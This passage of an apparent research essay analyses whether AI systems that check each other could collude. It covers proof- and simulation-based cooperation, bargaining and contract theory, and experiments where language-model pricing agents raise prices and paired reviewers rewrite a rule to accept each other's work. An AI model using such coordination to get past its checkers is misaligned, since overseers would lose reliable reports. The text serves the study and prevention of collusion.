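FairBot as described so far can't run on a real computer, because it would have to search through infinitely many proofs before giving up. Critch studied a version that considers only proofs of up to k characters. He proved that two such FairBots cooperate once k is large enough.

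His proof follows the one for Löb's theorem but also tracks the length of each step. The programs have to reason about their own limit k, and writing down k takes only about as many characters as it has digits. For a sensible way of encoding proofs, the length of the argument therefore grows roughly with the number of digits in k, so the argument fits within the limit once k is large enough.

Critch then extended the result to programs that differ in design and in their limits. He calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and if its limit allows extra characters for longer opponents. Any two fair programs cooperate when their limits are large enough. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's picture of superintelligences with different origins reaching a deal by reasoning about one another.

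But the theorem doesn't specify how large the limits must be, and searching for proofs can take an enormous amount of computation. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters, so no computer could try them all. A superintelligence would presumably search more cleverly, but it would still need a proof of the other system's behaviour, based on its code, that is short enough to find. Large neural networks consist mostly of billions of learned numbers, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, think that proving things about the output of such a network may be difficult or even impossible.

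### Simulation in place of proof

A system can find out what a program would do by running it, without proving anything. But if two programs each run the other before they choose, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with randomness. Its program cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the other program's action.

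When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without running a simulation. Each program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate with certainty. If ε is 0.1, a decision takes nine simulations on average.

Against a checker that always reports, the program stays silent only with probability ε. The reporting checker's expected score is 4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε, compared with 3 from cooperating, so it gains nothing by reporting as long as ε is at most 2/3. This is the same condition as in the repeated game, where the two checkers needed a δ of at least 1/3, with 1 − ε in place of δ. Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating on the first round and then copying the other player's last move. The simulations take the place of earlier rounds,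 so two systems that meet only once can behave as if they had a history.

This method suits neural networks better than proof does, because anyone who has a copy of a network can easily run it. The method would be simplest for two copies of one model. If two companies kept their models secret from each other, their systems could not use it on each other. Oesterheld told Filan that program equilibrium does not arise when the people deploying a system disclose nothing about how it works.

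Cooperation through simulation is harder in larger groups. Suppose each of twenty systems cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates the other nineteen. Each simulation then starts an average of 19(1 − ε) more, and the process is certain to end only if this number is no more than 1. ε must therefore be at least about 0.95, but then the systems nearly always cooperate by staying silent, whatever the others do, and nothing deters a defector. Cooper and colleagues add that blame is hard to assign, because a simulated player that defects may only be punishing a third player that it saw defect in a simulation of its own.

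Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how deep the simulations go, so that every branch ends, and each program can check the whole simulated history to see who defected first. With this addition, simulation supports almost every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem, for any number of players. They also prove that simulation without shared random numbers can't reach all of those outcomes in general, though it can when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move. Denying AI systems a common source of randomness, much as Drexler suggests denying them a common clock, would therefore block some collusive arrangements but not others.

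Programs that use different methods can also cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) pairs FairBot with the simulating program. If FairBot finds a proof that the simulator cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and the simulator copies it. A proof that the simulator cooperates thus implies that it does. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate. A slightly relaxed PrudentBot also cooperates with both of them. The program that looks for an exact copy of itself cooperates with none of these three.

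This is probably the best mathematical support for the idea that independently built systems could reach a deal. But all of the programs in the note come from people trying to produce cooperation. Oesterheld also concedes in his interview with Filan that "robust" has no agreed formal definition here. Researchers haven't settled which differences between programs should count as harmless. For instance, it is unclear how a program should treat a partner that cooperates only 95% of the time.

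### Agents that reason alike

Critch describes a puzzle in which two FairBots run on separate computers and print their moves at the same moment. Neither printout can affect the other, so causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes, seems to recommend printing "defect". But FairBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate, so it would also print "defect" against any program that did, including one that followed this reasoning.

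Some philosophers and game theorists had argued long before this that rational players should cooperate even without reading any code. They reasoned that two perfectly rational players in the same situation will make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer cooperation. Howard compared them to two good students who do the same sum and must arrive at the same answer. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. He believed that knowing the other player to be about equally intelligent was enough to justify it, a claim that Barasz and colleagues consider controversial at the least. The economist Ken Binmore objected that a rational player must also be ready for opponents who think differently. He compared anyone who wasn't to a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that his play would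 have won if the others had played correctly.

Functional decision theory, a logical decision theory that Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, makes the idea more precise. An agent that follows it treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that would have the best results, given everything else that depends on the same function. A checker facing an exact copy of itself in the same position stays silent, because the copy will make the same choice, and silence then brings 3 points while reporting brings 1. The checker doesn't need to communicate, remember anything or inspect any code, as long as it knows that the other checker is a copy.

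The theory is much harder to apply to systems that are merely similar. An agent would have to work out what its own decision implies about the output of a different function, and there is no generally accepted method for doing this. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) avoids the problem by representing similarity as a number b. When a player considers changing its choice, it assumes that each other player would make the same change with probability b.

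If both checkers are silent and one considers reporting, it expects b × 1 + (1 − b) × 4 = 4 − 3b points, which is no better than the 3 it gets by staying silent if b is at least 1/3. If both are reporting and one considers silence, it expects 3b points, which is better than the 1 it gets by reporting if b is more than 1/3. So mutual silence is the only stable outcome when b is above 1/3, and mutual reporting is the only one when b is below it. A partner that copied a checker's choice a third of the time and otherwise tossed a coin would match it two thirds of the time, which is also how accurate the predictions had to be for Yudkowsky's argument to work in a single round.

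One third is a low threshold, but it applies only to two systems with these payoffs. In the earlier example of twenty critics, silence earned 10 points if everyone stayed silent and lost 10 if anyone reported, while a report always earned 1. If all twenty are reporting, a critic that switches to silence gains only if the other nineteen switch with it, which has probability b¹⁹. Mutual reporting therefore remains stable unless b is above about 0.969, so critics can be quite similar and still have no reason to stop reporting. But if they all started out silent, that would be stable too.

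*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* constructs a game for two identically placed players that, at any level of partial similarity (0 < b < 1), has no equilibrium in which both follow the same strategy. Agents therefore do not necessarily become steadily better at coordinating as they become more alike.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) instead lets players observe some measure of how much their policies differ. A player might stay silent if the difference is below a threshold and report if it is above. Two checkers with this rule see that they are alike, so both stay silent. Suppose a checker that always reports is mistaken for similar with probability m. Its expected score is 4m + (1 − m) = 1 + 3m points, which is no better than the 3 points for mutual silence as long as m is at most 2/3, so the measure only has to detect it a third of the time. But the measure has to pick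 up the relevant difference. A checker could be identical to its partner except that it reports partners who look similar, and if the measure missed this, the partner would stay silent and be reported.

Under certain assumptions about the measure, the paper also proves that if one player acts as it would towards a dissimilar opponent, any equilibrium must already be an equilibrium of the original game. For the two checkers, this means that both report. If the designers could keep the systems from learning how alike they were, or give them reason to believe that they were different, the systems could not collude in this way.

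All of these arguments also put the players in the same position, but many checks go only one way. Suppose one system only writes plans and another only reviews them. With the checkers' payoffs, an unreported flaw is worth 3 points to the planner and nothing to the reviewer, while a report earns the reviewer 1 point. A reviewer that knows its role gains nothing from silence, even if the planner is its copy. But if designers assign the roles at random, a shared policy of silence is worth 1.5 points on average before the copies learn their roles, and a policy of reporting is worth 0.5. An agent that stuck to whichever policy looked best beforehand would stay silent even after learning that it was the reviewer. Some versions of logical decision theory recommend this. Permanent roles remove the simple exchange of favours, but they might not prevent collusion between agents that reason this way.

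### Mutual reporting as an equilibrium

If one checker's program always reports, the other does best by reporting too, which earns it 1 point instead of 0. Two programs that always report are therefore in equilibrium, however well each can read, simulate or prove things about the other. Tennenholtz's theorem covers this outcome as well as mutual silence, because 1 point is the most each checker can guarantee itself. The calculation with partial similarity does single out silence when b is above 1/3, but only if each checker treats its own choice as partly deciding the other's. A checker that took the other's choice as given would still report.

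There is still a case for expecting capable agents to choose conditional programs. The table shows the points each program on the left earns against each program at the top.

| | Always silent | Always reports | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always silent** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Always reports** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

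PrudentBot does at least as well as every other program here, whichever opponent it meets. A player choosing among these four would risk nothing by submitting it, and if both players reasoned this way, they would cooperate. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's expectation that superintelligences would find the outcome they all prefer.

PrudentBot's advantage depends on the opponent's program, though. Against an opponent that always reports, PrudentBot scores only as well as a program that always reports. If designers could also read the programs and gave an extra half point for reporting unconditionally, PrudentBot would score worse against that opponent. Neither player could then improve on mutual reporting by changing only its own program.

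None of these proofs includes a designer who is trying to prevent cooperation. The payoffs, what the players remember and what they can see of one another are all fixed. In Tennenholtz's account, the players are the programmers, who write their programs to win points. People who install AI checkers want flaws reported, and if they could write both programs, they would make both always report. With a neural network, they can only train it and test how it behaves, and no theorem about equilibrium shows which of these programs the trained network will resemble.

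## Theoretical results on why cooperation and collusion fail

FairBot and the other cooperating programs play games in which everyone knows the payoffs and there is only one cooperative outcome to agree on. Most bargaining is harder because each side knows things the other doesn't, there are many ways to divide the gain, and either side may later break its word. Rational parties can therefore fail to reach a deal even when all of them would benefit from one. Designers who rely on AI systems to check one another would like to cause such failures between those systems.

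### Why rational parties fight

War destroys things both sides want, so both would do better to settle their dispute by agreement. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops them. In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, and both prefer any division that gives each more than $30.

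Fearon finds two convincing explanations for war between rational states. One is private information that its owner has a reason to misrepresent. Suppose A and B are dividing $100, and A can make one final offer. War is worth $30 to A. B would get $50 on average from a war, minus a cost of fighting that is equally likely to be $5 or $40, so war is worth either $45 or $10 to B. Only B knows which. If A offers $45, B always accepts and A keeps $55. If A offers $10, B accepts only half the time, but A expects 0.5 × $90 + 0.5 × $30 = $60. A therefore makes the low offer, and they fight half the time. B can't prevent this by saying its cost is low, because it would say the same if its cost were high. Powell (2006) describes this as a trade-off between risk and return, since a larger offer makes peace more likely but leaves A with less.

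The other explanation is that the parties can't commit to a deal. Suppose that A and B are evenly matched today, but A will have a 95% chance of winning next year. War will then be worth $75 to A, so B can expect at most $25 next year, whatever A promises now. Fighting today is worth $30 to B. If most of the benefit comes later, B will attack unless A can bind itself to its promise. Fearon thinks that preventive wars between rational states arise this way. AI systems that planned to share the world after defeating people would have the same problem, and a system that expected to end up the weakest would have a reason to report the plot.

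Fearon is less convinced that wars happen because some prizes cannot be divided. Rivals can take turns, compensate each other or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to allocate construction contracts. The coin flip for control of the universe in the thread with Yudkowsky was a deal of this kind.

### How much private information costs

In the final-offer example, an even split would have satisfied both sides whatever B's costs were, but they fought because A tried to get more. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether a better bargaining procedure could always prevent such failures.

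They consider a seller whose object is worth s to the seller and b to a buyer. Each knows only its own value. An ideal procedure would meet four conditions:

- Each side does best by being honest if the other is honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider pays a subsidy.
- The object changes hands whenever b is greater than s.

Myerson and Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each privately know what a good is worth to them. They proved that no bargaining procedure can meet four conditions at once: the two trade exactly when the buyer values the good more, honesty is in both sides' interest, neither side expects to lose by taking part, and no outside subsidy is needed. The result holds if the two values are independent, their ranges overlap, and every value within each range is possible. It covers haggling, sealed offers and mediation alike, because any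 equilibrium of any bargaining game has an equivalent procedure in which both sides honestly report their values to a mediator, who then does what their strategies would have done.

In the standard case, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be 1/6, and a buyer with value v would trade with probability v. A buyer with a slightly higher value, v + Δ, could claim a value of v and gain an extra Δ whenever it traded. To keep that buyer honest, the procedure must give it at least Δv more than it gives a buyer with value v. Adding up these increments from zero gives v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, sellers also need an average of 1/6 to be honest. The two sides together need 1/3, but trade produces only half of that, as the textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite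 Theorem* points out.

The best procedure gives up the least valuable trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the average gap between b and s, among the trades that take place, must be at least 1/2. Among all worthwhile trades it is only 1/3. If trade requires a gap of at least t, the average gap is t + (1 − t)/3, which reaches 1/2 when t is 1/4. The expected gain is then

∫ g(1 − g) dg from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64,

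which is 27/32 of the available 1/6, or about 84%. About 44% of the worthwhile trades fail, but these are the ones in which there was least to gain.

A simple game achieves this result. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In equilibrium, a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. If s is 0.4 and b is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they miss a trade worth 0.2 to them in total because each tried to get a better price.

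This is limited comfort for designers who hope that AI systems will fail to collude. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best procedure captures at least half of the possible gain, whatever the distributions of the two values. Kang and Vondrák (2019) calculate in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* that even fixing the price at 1/2 captures 75% of the gain in the standard case. With a fixed price, neither side has to guess the other's value or has any reason to lie.

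The theorem also doesn't apply when both sides already know they can gain from trading. If every possible seller values the object below 0.4 and every possible buyer values it above 0.6, they can always trade at 0.5. Two AI systems are in this position if both prefer half the universe to shutdown and both know it. Garratt and Pycia add that the theorem depends on quasi-linear utility, which means an extra unit of money is worth the same to an agent however much it already has.

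An ordinary market loses a smaller share of its potential gains as the number of worthwhile trades grows. According to *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026), a procedure that gives up at most the least profitable of k worthwhile trades keeps at least 1 − 1/k of the gains, or 95% for twenty trades. Conspirators who need everyone's silence get little help from this result because, unlike buyers in a large market, they can't replace someone who holds out for more.

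### Commitment races and different ideas of fairness

Binding commitments solve some bargaining problems and create others. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash. Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about consequences have an incentive to commit early, before they have thought or learned enough to commit well.

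He gives the example of two AGIs that each modify themselves to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of a resource, and A can use any amount but B can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two thirds of what each could use. If A has committed to the second rule and B to the first, they demand a total of 117 units, each thinks the other is a bully, and they go to war.

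One objection is that a superintelligence would foresee this and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that an agent gains by committing before others do, so it may commit before it is wise enough to foresee the danger. He also thinks AI systems could make much more drastic commitments than people can, because they could alter their own code. But he doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome.

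*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence, took the opposite view. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and narrowed the claim to say that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between commitments from escalating. The theoretical question remains open.

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) defines costly conflict as an outcome that is worse for everyone than another available outcome. Disagreement over which equilibrium to choose can cause such conflict even if the parties keep no secrets. In the cookie game, for example, each agent might insist on an equilibrium in which it steals more often than the other. Two identical checkers have less reason to disagree, because mutual silence affects both equally. Disagreement about terms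 is therefore more likely to prevent collusion between different systems in different roles than between copies with the same job.

### Contracts that exploit the colluders' ignorance

The same theory applies when one AI system tries to buy another's silence. Suppose a reviewer's silence about a flaw is worth v to the planner, and the reviewer loses c by staying silent. Both values are again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The designers add a bonus r for reporting, which raises the reviewer's loss from silence to c + r. If the two systems know each other's values, they can make a deal whenever v exceeds c + r, which has probability (1 − r)²/2. If each knows only its own value, Myerson and Satterthwaite's method shows that v must exceed c + r by at least (1 − r)/4, and the probability of a deal falls to 9(1 − r)²/32. To limit deals to one pair in eight, the designers need a bonus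 of 1/2 in the first case and 1/3 in the second.

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort developed a general theory of collusion in papers from 1997 and 2000. They treat collusion as a side contract, drawn up by a mediator who doesn't know the colluders' private information. The side contract must therefore give each colluder a reason to sign it and to be honest with the mediator. The person in charge, called the principal, designs the official contract to be collusion-proof, meaning that no side contract is worth signing.

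Laffont and Martimort assume that colluders will keep to a side contract once they have signed it, which favours the colluders. They also assume that the colluders have secrets from each other, which may not be true of two copies of one model that have read the same documents.

Their later paper allows the agents' information to be correlated, as it would be for two critics reading the same plan. If the critics are honest, a principal could learn a lot cheaply by comparing their reports. Collusion makes this more expensive because the critics can agree on what to report.

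Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim showed in 2006 that, in a broad class of cases, collusion need not reduce the principal's payoff. Their contracts work regardless of exactly how the colluders bargain. The approach resembles selling the project to the agents as a group. Suppose that a sound plan is worth 10 to the designers and a flawed one loses them 50. If the critics' combined reward equals the project's value minus a fixed fee, the critics bear the whole loss from approving a flawed plan. They can still collude, but they can't gain at the designers' expense.

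This requires agents that are indifferent to risk, can bear losses and accept the contract before they collude. The designers must also be able to measure the harm and control everything the critics want. An AI system that hopes to seize resources for itself can ignore a loss of 50 points, and a flaw that nobody discovers until it is too late won't reduce anyone's reward in time.

### Rewards for the first to confess

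Competition authorities try to make cartel members afraid of one another through leniency programmes, under which the first member to confess escapes punishment. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) give the example of a cartel of European truck manufacturers, which the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Members that cooperated later got smaller reductions.

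Consider two AI systems that each gain 10 points if their collusion succeeds and lose 30 if anyone exposes it. An audit catches them 10% of the time, so if both stay silent, each expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 points. The first to confess gets 0 instead of −30. If both try to confess, each has an even chance of being first and expects −15. A system that is certain the other will stay silent does better by staying silent too. But if it thinks the other's chance of confessing is above 2/7 (about 29%), it does better by confessing.

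A reward for confessing makes silence harder to sustain. If the first to confess gets more than 6 points, mutual silence is no longer an equilibrium. This assumes that neither system can commit in advance to staying silent, and that each treats the other's choice as independent of its own.

Idowu and colleagues suggest that AI platforms could reward the first system to hand over relevant records, and give smaller rewards for later or incomplete disclosures. Platforms could also add agents whose only task is to report collusion. These agents might watch other agents' messages without taking part, or disturb the environment to see whether suspicious coordination persists.

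Fear of retaliation is another reason to stay silent. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee that addresses this fear for pricing algorithms. An authority promises to compensate the first algorithm to cut its price for any lost revenue, but only if the others cut theirs to punish it. This weakens the threat of punishment that sustains collusion in a repeated game, so each algorithm can leave the cartel safely. If the promise works, they all return to competitive prices at once and the authority never has to pay.

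Other features of human leniency programmes carry over less well to AI systems. A company can support its confession with emails and minutes, but Idowu and colleagues point out that an AI system's account of its internal workings may be very hard to verify. Ambitious systems might file false reports against rivals. A system that has learned to collude through trial and error may not represent its behaviour as collusion, so it may have nothing to confess. A developer can also reset or slightly modify a punished system, which makes it unclear who bears the punishment.

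Results from auction design are easier to apply to AI systems. In an open auction, cartel members can see who breaks their agreement and punish them immediately. With sealed bids, a member can secretly undercut the others and win the contract. An AI critic that sends its verdict only to people can also defect without the other AI systems seeing it.

### If AI systems have better tools for making deals

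Many of these obstacles depend on limits that AI systems might overcome. In an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton and colleagues suggest much the same tools as MIRI did: AGIs could inspect copies of each other, or build a successor to carry out a treaty.

Sharing information also carries a risk. A seller that reveals it would accept 0.4 may be offered only 0.41. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases where the other side would use full information to take all the gain, and finds that being able to disclose evidence can leave the informed party worse off in some equilibria.

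DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, propose a device that makes disclosure conditional. A system could, for example, commit to reveal its value only to a partner whose program also reveals its value and then splits the gain evenly. With proof of both values, the buyer and seller could complete every worthwhile trade, including the 44% that otherwise fail. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem that gives sufficient conditions for such fully efficient outcomes without an outside mediator. They also construct programs that approximately implement the device, extending the work on program equilibrium.

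This is a good reply to the argument from private information if the disclosures can be verified. A system must be sure that the copy it inspects is the one that will act, and that its tests reveal what the copy values. Clifton and colleagues also argue that better tools might not prevent conflict, because strategic pressures early in the development of AGI could interfere with their use.

Binding commitments would also undermine leniency programmes. In the example with the 10% audit, each system could bind itself to stay silent if and only if the other did. A reward of 7 points would no longer break up the pair, because neither could claim it while the other stayed silent. If the systems could share their points, they would prefer silence to any reward below 42, because silence is worth 12 to them together and reporting would make one of them lose 30. But once the reward exceeded 30, a pair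 could profit by staging collusion, reporting it and sharing the proceeds. Idowu and colleagues warn of this kind of abuse, with agents taking turns to collude and confess.

Raising the penalty works better against such a pair. If an audit succeeds 10% of the time, a penalty above 90 gives silence a negative expected value for both systems, so they have no joint gain from colluding. Improving the audit has the same effect.

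Systems that still disagreed about terms could agree on a fallback that limits the damage. In the dispute over 100 units, A demanded 67 and B demanded 50. One possible fallback gives each system what it would have got by accepting the other's demand. A then gets 50 and B gets 33, which is much better than a war that leaves both with nothing. But under this rule, neither system would lose anything by raising its own demand to 100, and if both did so, neither would get anything. A fallback therefore needs some way to discourage higher demands, or the original disagreement returns in a different form.

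### What designers can withhold

A reviewer has little legitimate need for most of these tools. It can judge a plan without seeing the planner's code, building a successor or sending the planner private messages. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents different views of their environment, delaying their feedback and changing their pseudonyms, so that they can't easily tell whether a partner has kept its word. Designers could also randomize each reviewer's bonus and hide it from the others, which would create the private information that Laffont and Martimort's theory relies on. The reviewers would still need a reliable way to report to people, because a restriction that blocks messages between colluders might also block a confession.

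Some tools for collusion are much harder to withhold. Two copies of a model can learn about each other by examining themselves, and agents that write software together may have to read one another's code. An even split is so obvious a rule that two systems could settle on it without communicating. Private information then mainly prevents deals with small gains, but the deals that worry Yudkowsky offer enormous gains.

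Designers may also have good reasons to give AI systems tools for disclosing information and keeping agreements. Systems that act for different companies or countries could do great harm if they got into a commitment race, and the people they represent would want them to use these tools. Kokotajlo and the Center on Long-Term Risk study these failures to prevent them. The safest arrangement may be to give the tools to systems that negotiate on people's behalf and deny them to systems that check the negotiators' work. That requires developers to keep the two kinds of system apart, which will be difficult if both are copies of one general-purpose model.

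## Controlled experiments with pricing algorithms and language-model agents

Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple pricing algorithms can learn to charge above the competitive price without communicating or being told to collude. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer later found that language models do the same, possibly faster.

Those studies mostly paired identical or nearly identical sellers, whereas Drexler's argument relies on differences between systems. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of difference one at a time, which makes their study one of the most direct tests of whether such differences prevent collusion.

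### Sellers that differ

Each agent in the study sells a product that costs $1 to make. In every round it sets a price, then learns how much it sold and what profit it made. It can normally see its rival's past prices, but not the formula that links prices to sales. It also writes a plan, which it sees again in the next round. With two sellers, the competitive price (the Nash equilibrium of a single round) is $1.47. A monopolist selling both products would charge $1.92.

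The agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Keppo and colleagues told the patient agents to give the next round 95% as much weight as the current one, and the short-sighted agents to give it none. They ran each of ten arrangements ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. A run ended early if all prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

| Sellers | Average price | Rise over $1.47 |
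|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, only one sees its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Two patient agents of different sizes | $1.78 | 21% |
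| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

The patient agents often explained their prices as a way to avoid a price war. The price rise was about half as large when the agents differed in patience, and about a third as large when they had unequal data.

Keppo and colleagues had predicted both effects from the theory of repeated games. Let D be what a seller earns in a round by cheating on a collusive price, C what it earns by colluding, and N what it earns once collusion has broken down. If its rival notices cheating with probability ρ, the seller keeps colluding only when

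δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)).

In the cookie game, D is 2, C is 1 and N is 0. The threshold is 1/2 if the other agent always notices cheating, and 2/3 if it notices half the time. Every seller has to meet the threshold, so one impatient or poorly watched seller is enough to end the collusion.

The results moved in the predicted direction, but the theory doesn't explain their size. In theory, collusion is impossible when one seller gives the future no weight, yet the mixed pair still charged 10% more than the competitive price. The 7% rise with unequal data may not be collusion. In a typical run, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60 and the other agent undercut it at $1.55. By the study's demand formula, the most profitable reply to $1.60 in a single round is about $1.53, so the better-informed agent responded roughly as an ordinary competitor would to a rival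 that had priced too high.

The Q-learners, which learn by trial and error, had trained against each other before they were paired with the language models. None of these mixed pairs settled on a price in 1,000 rounds. The language model often tried to hold a steady price, but the Q-learner kept changing its own. The table gives the lower of their two final prices, so it may understate the average price customers paid. A longer run might have ended differently, since Keppo and colleagues counted a Q-learner as trained only after its preferred choices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

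Pairing models of different sizes gave almost no protection against collusion. The 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter one took an average of 458 rounds to settle, versus 195 for two large models, but they reached nearly the same price. The larger model set a steady price early, and the smaller one gradually followed. Both were Qwen models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, so they differed much more in ability than in background. Designers who hope to prevent collusion by using a smaller model as a checker should probably also choose one from a different family, though this experiment doesn't show that this would be enough.

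### Larger groups of sellers

Adding sellers seems to have weakened collusion, but the table overstates the effect because Keppo and colleagues measured every price rise against the competitive price for two sellers. In their demand formula, the competitive price falls to about $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. The sellers' prices were about 46%, 23% and 15% above those levels. Five sellers never settled on a common price, but they still charged noticeably more than the competitive price.

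The three agents did best, averaging $2.00, which is what a monopolist with three such products would charge. The price is also a round number, which may have made it easier to agree on.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar game in which groups of three to eight agents colluded. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. The account is brief and gives no average prices, so it is hard to compare with the runs in which five sellers failed to settle. But it shows that a larger group can still collude when every agent can see the others' prices.

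Collusion among AI critics might be easier to break up than collusion among sellers. One critic can end a cover-up by reporting it, whereas a seller that cuts its price takes only some of the others' customers, and the others can respond in the next round.

### A newer model and an instruction not to collude

Keppo and colleagues repeated the main tests with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model from OpenAI, running each arrangement five times. Two patient agents raised the price by 57%, to $2.31. The price rose by 36% when the agents had unequal patience and by 42% when they had unequal data. These differences again lowered the price, but it stayed well above any price that two DeepSeek agents had reached.

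At $2.31, both sellers were charging more than a monopolist would and losing so many customers that they gained little from the high price. If each charged the average price, the demand formula gives each a profit of about $0.24 per potential customer, compared with $0.22 under competition and $0.34 at the monopoly price. The same calculation gives about $0.33 for the pair with unequal patience and $0.32 for the pair with unequal data. So these differences between the sellers probably made collusion more profitable by bringing the price closer to the monopoly price. A high price harms customers either way, but it is an unreliable measure of how well two systems can find a joint gain.

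An instruction not to collude had a large effect on prices. With it, two patient agents priced 29% below the competitive level, close to cost. The pair with unequal patience priced 28% below that level, and the pair with unequal data priced 2% below. Two short-sighted agents had already priced 29% below the competitive level without the instruction. GPT-5-mini agents thus tended to price too low whenever they weren't colluding, and the instruction didn't make them price like normal competitors. If a reviewer responded to a similar instruction by rejecting every plan, it would be about as useless as one that approved every plan.

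Instructions may also work less well in other kinds of markets. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which firms chose quantities instead of prices. A rule against collusion given only in the prompt was unreliable, but an enforced rule worked.

### Reviewers that stop asking for evidence

Pricing games leave out the arrangement that matters most for AI safety, in which AI systems check each other's work. Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang studied such an arrangement in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). Luo, Fu and colleagues describe this experiment in detail and build on it in *PROVE* (2026).

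Two agents work together for ten episodes. In each episode, both complete a task, such as checking a piece of code, exchange short messages, and then accept or reject each other's work. A rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received the complete log of what the other did. The logs typically run from 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but an agent can send only about 1,000, so the rule never permits acceptance. After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts were right about the work itself, and each writes a private note that it keeps for later episodes.

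Every correct verdict earns each agent 10 points. The model that Luo and colleagues used completed about 87% of its tasks correctly, so accepting another agent's work earns each agent 8.7 points on average, and rejecting it earns each 1.3. Over the two verdicts, each agent averages 17.4 points if both accept, 10 if only one does, and 2.6 if neither does.

This game reverses the incentive in the game between the two checkers, where each gained a point by reporting, regardless of what the other did. Here each agent gains 7.4 points by accepting, regardless of what the other does, so the scoring rewards the unsupported acceptance that the designers forbade. The agents need no promise or threat, because neither has a reason to defect.

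Luo and colleagues report that Shi, Zhang and Yang found collusion in 93.6% of runs across ten models. They counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted without the complete log, which never happened in the first episode. The agents began by following the rule, learned that their rejections had been wrong, and then wrote notes that reinterpreted the rule. Qwen3.6 agents that were still rejecting accepted next in 63.8% of cases after such a note and in 11.4% after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%.

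This counts as collusion, since the people responsible wanted the agents to follow the rule. But the agents weren't hiding each other's mistakes, and most of the work they accepted was correct. The experiment is good evidence that a badly chosen reward can make reviewers careless together. It is much weaker evidence that reviewers would cooperate to protect a dangerous plan, or that they would collude under a reward that encouraged them to follow the rule.

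### Removing the reward and replacing a partner

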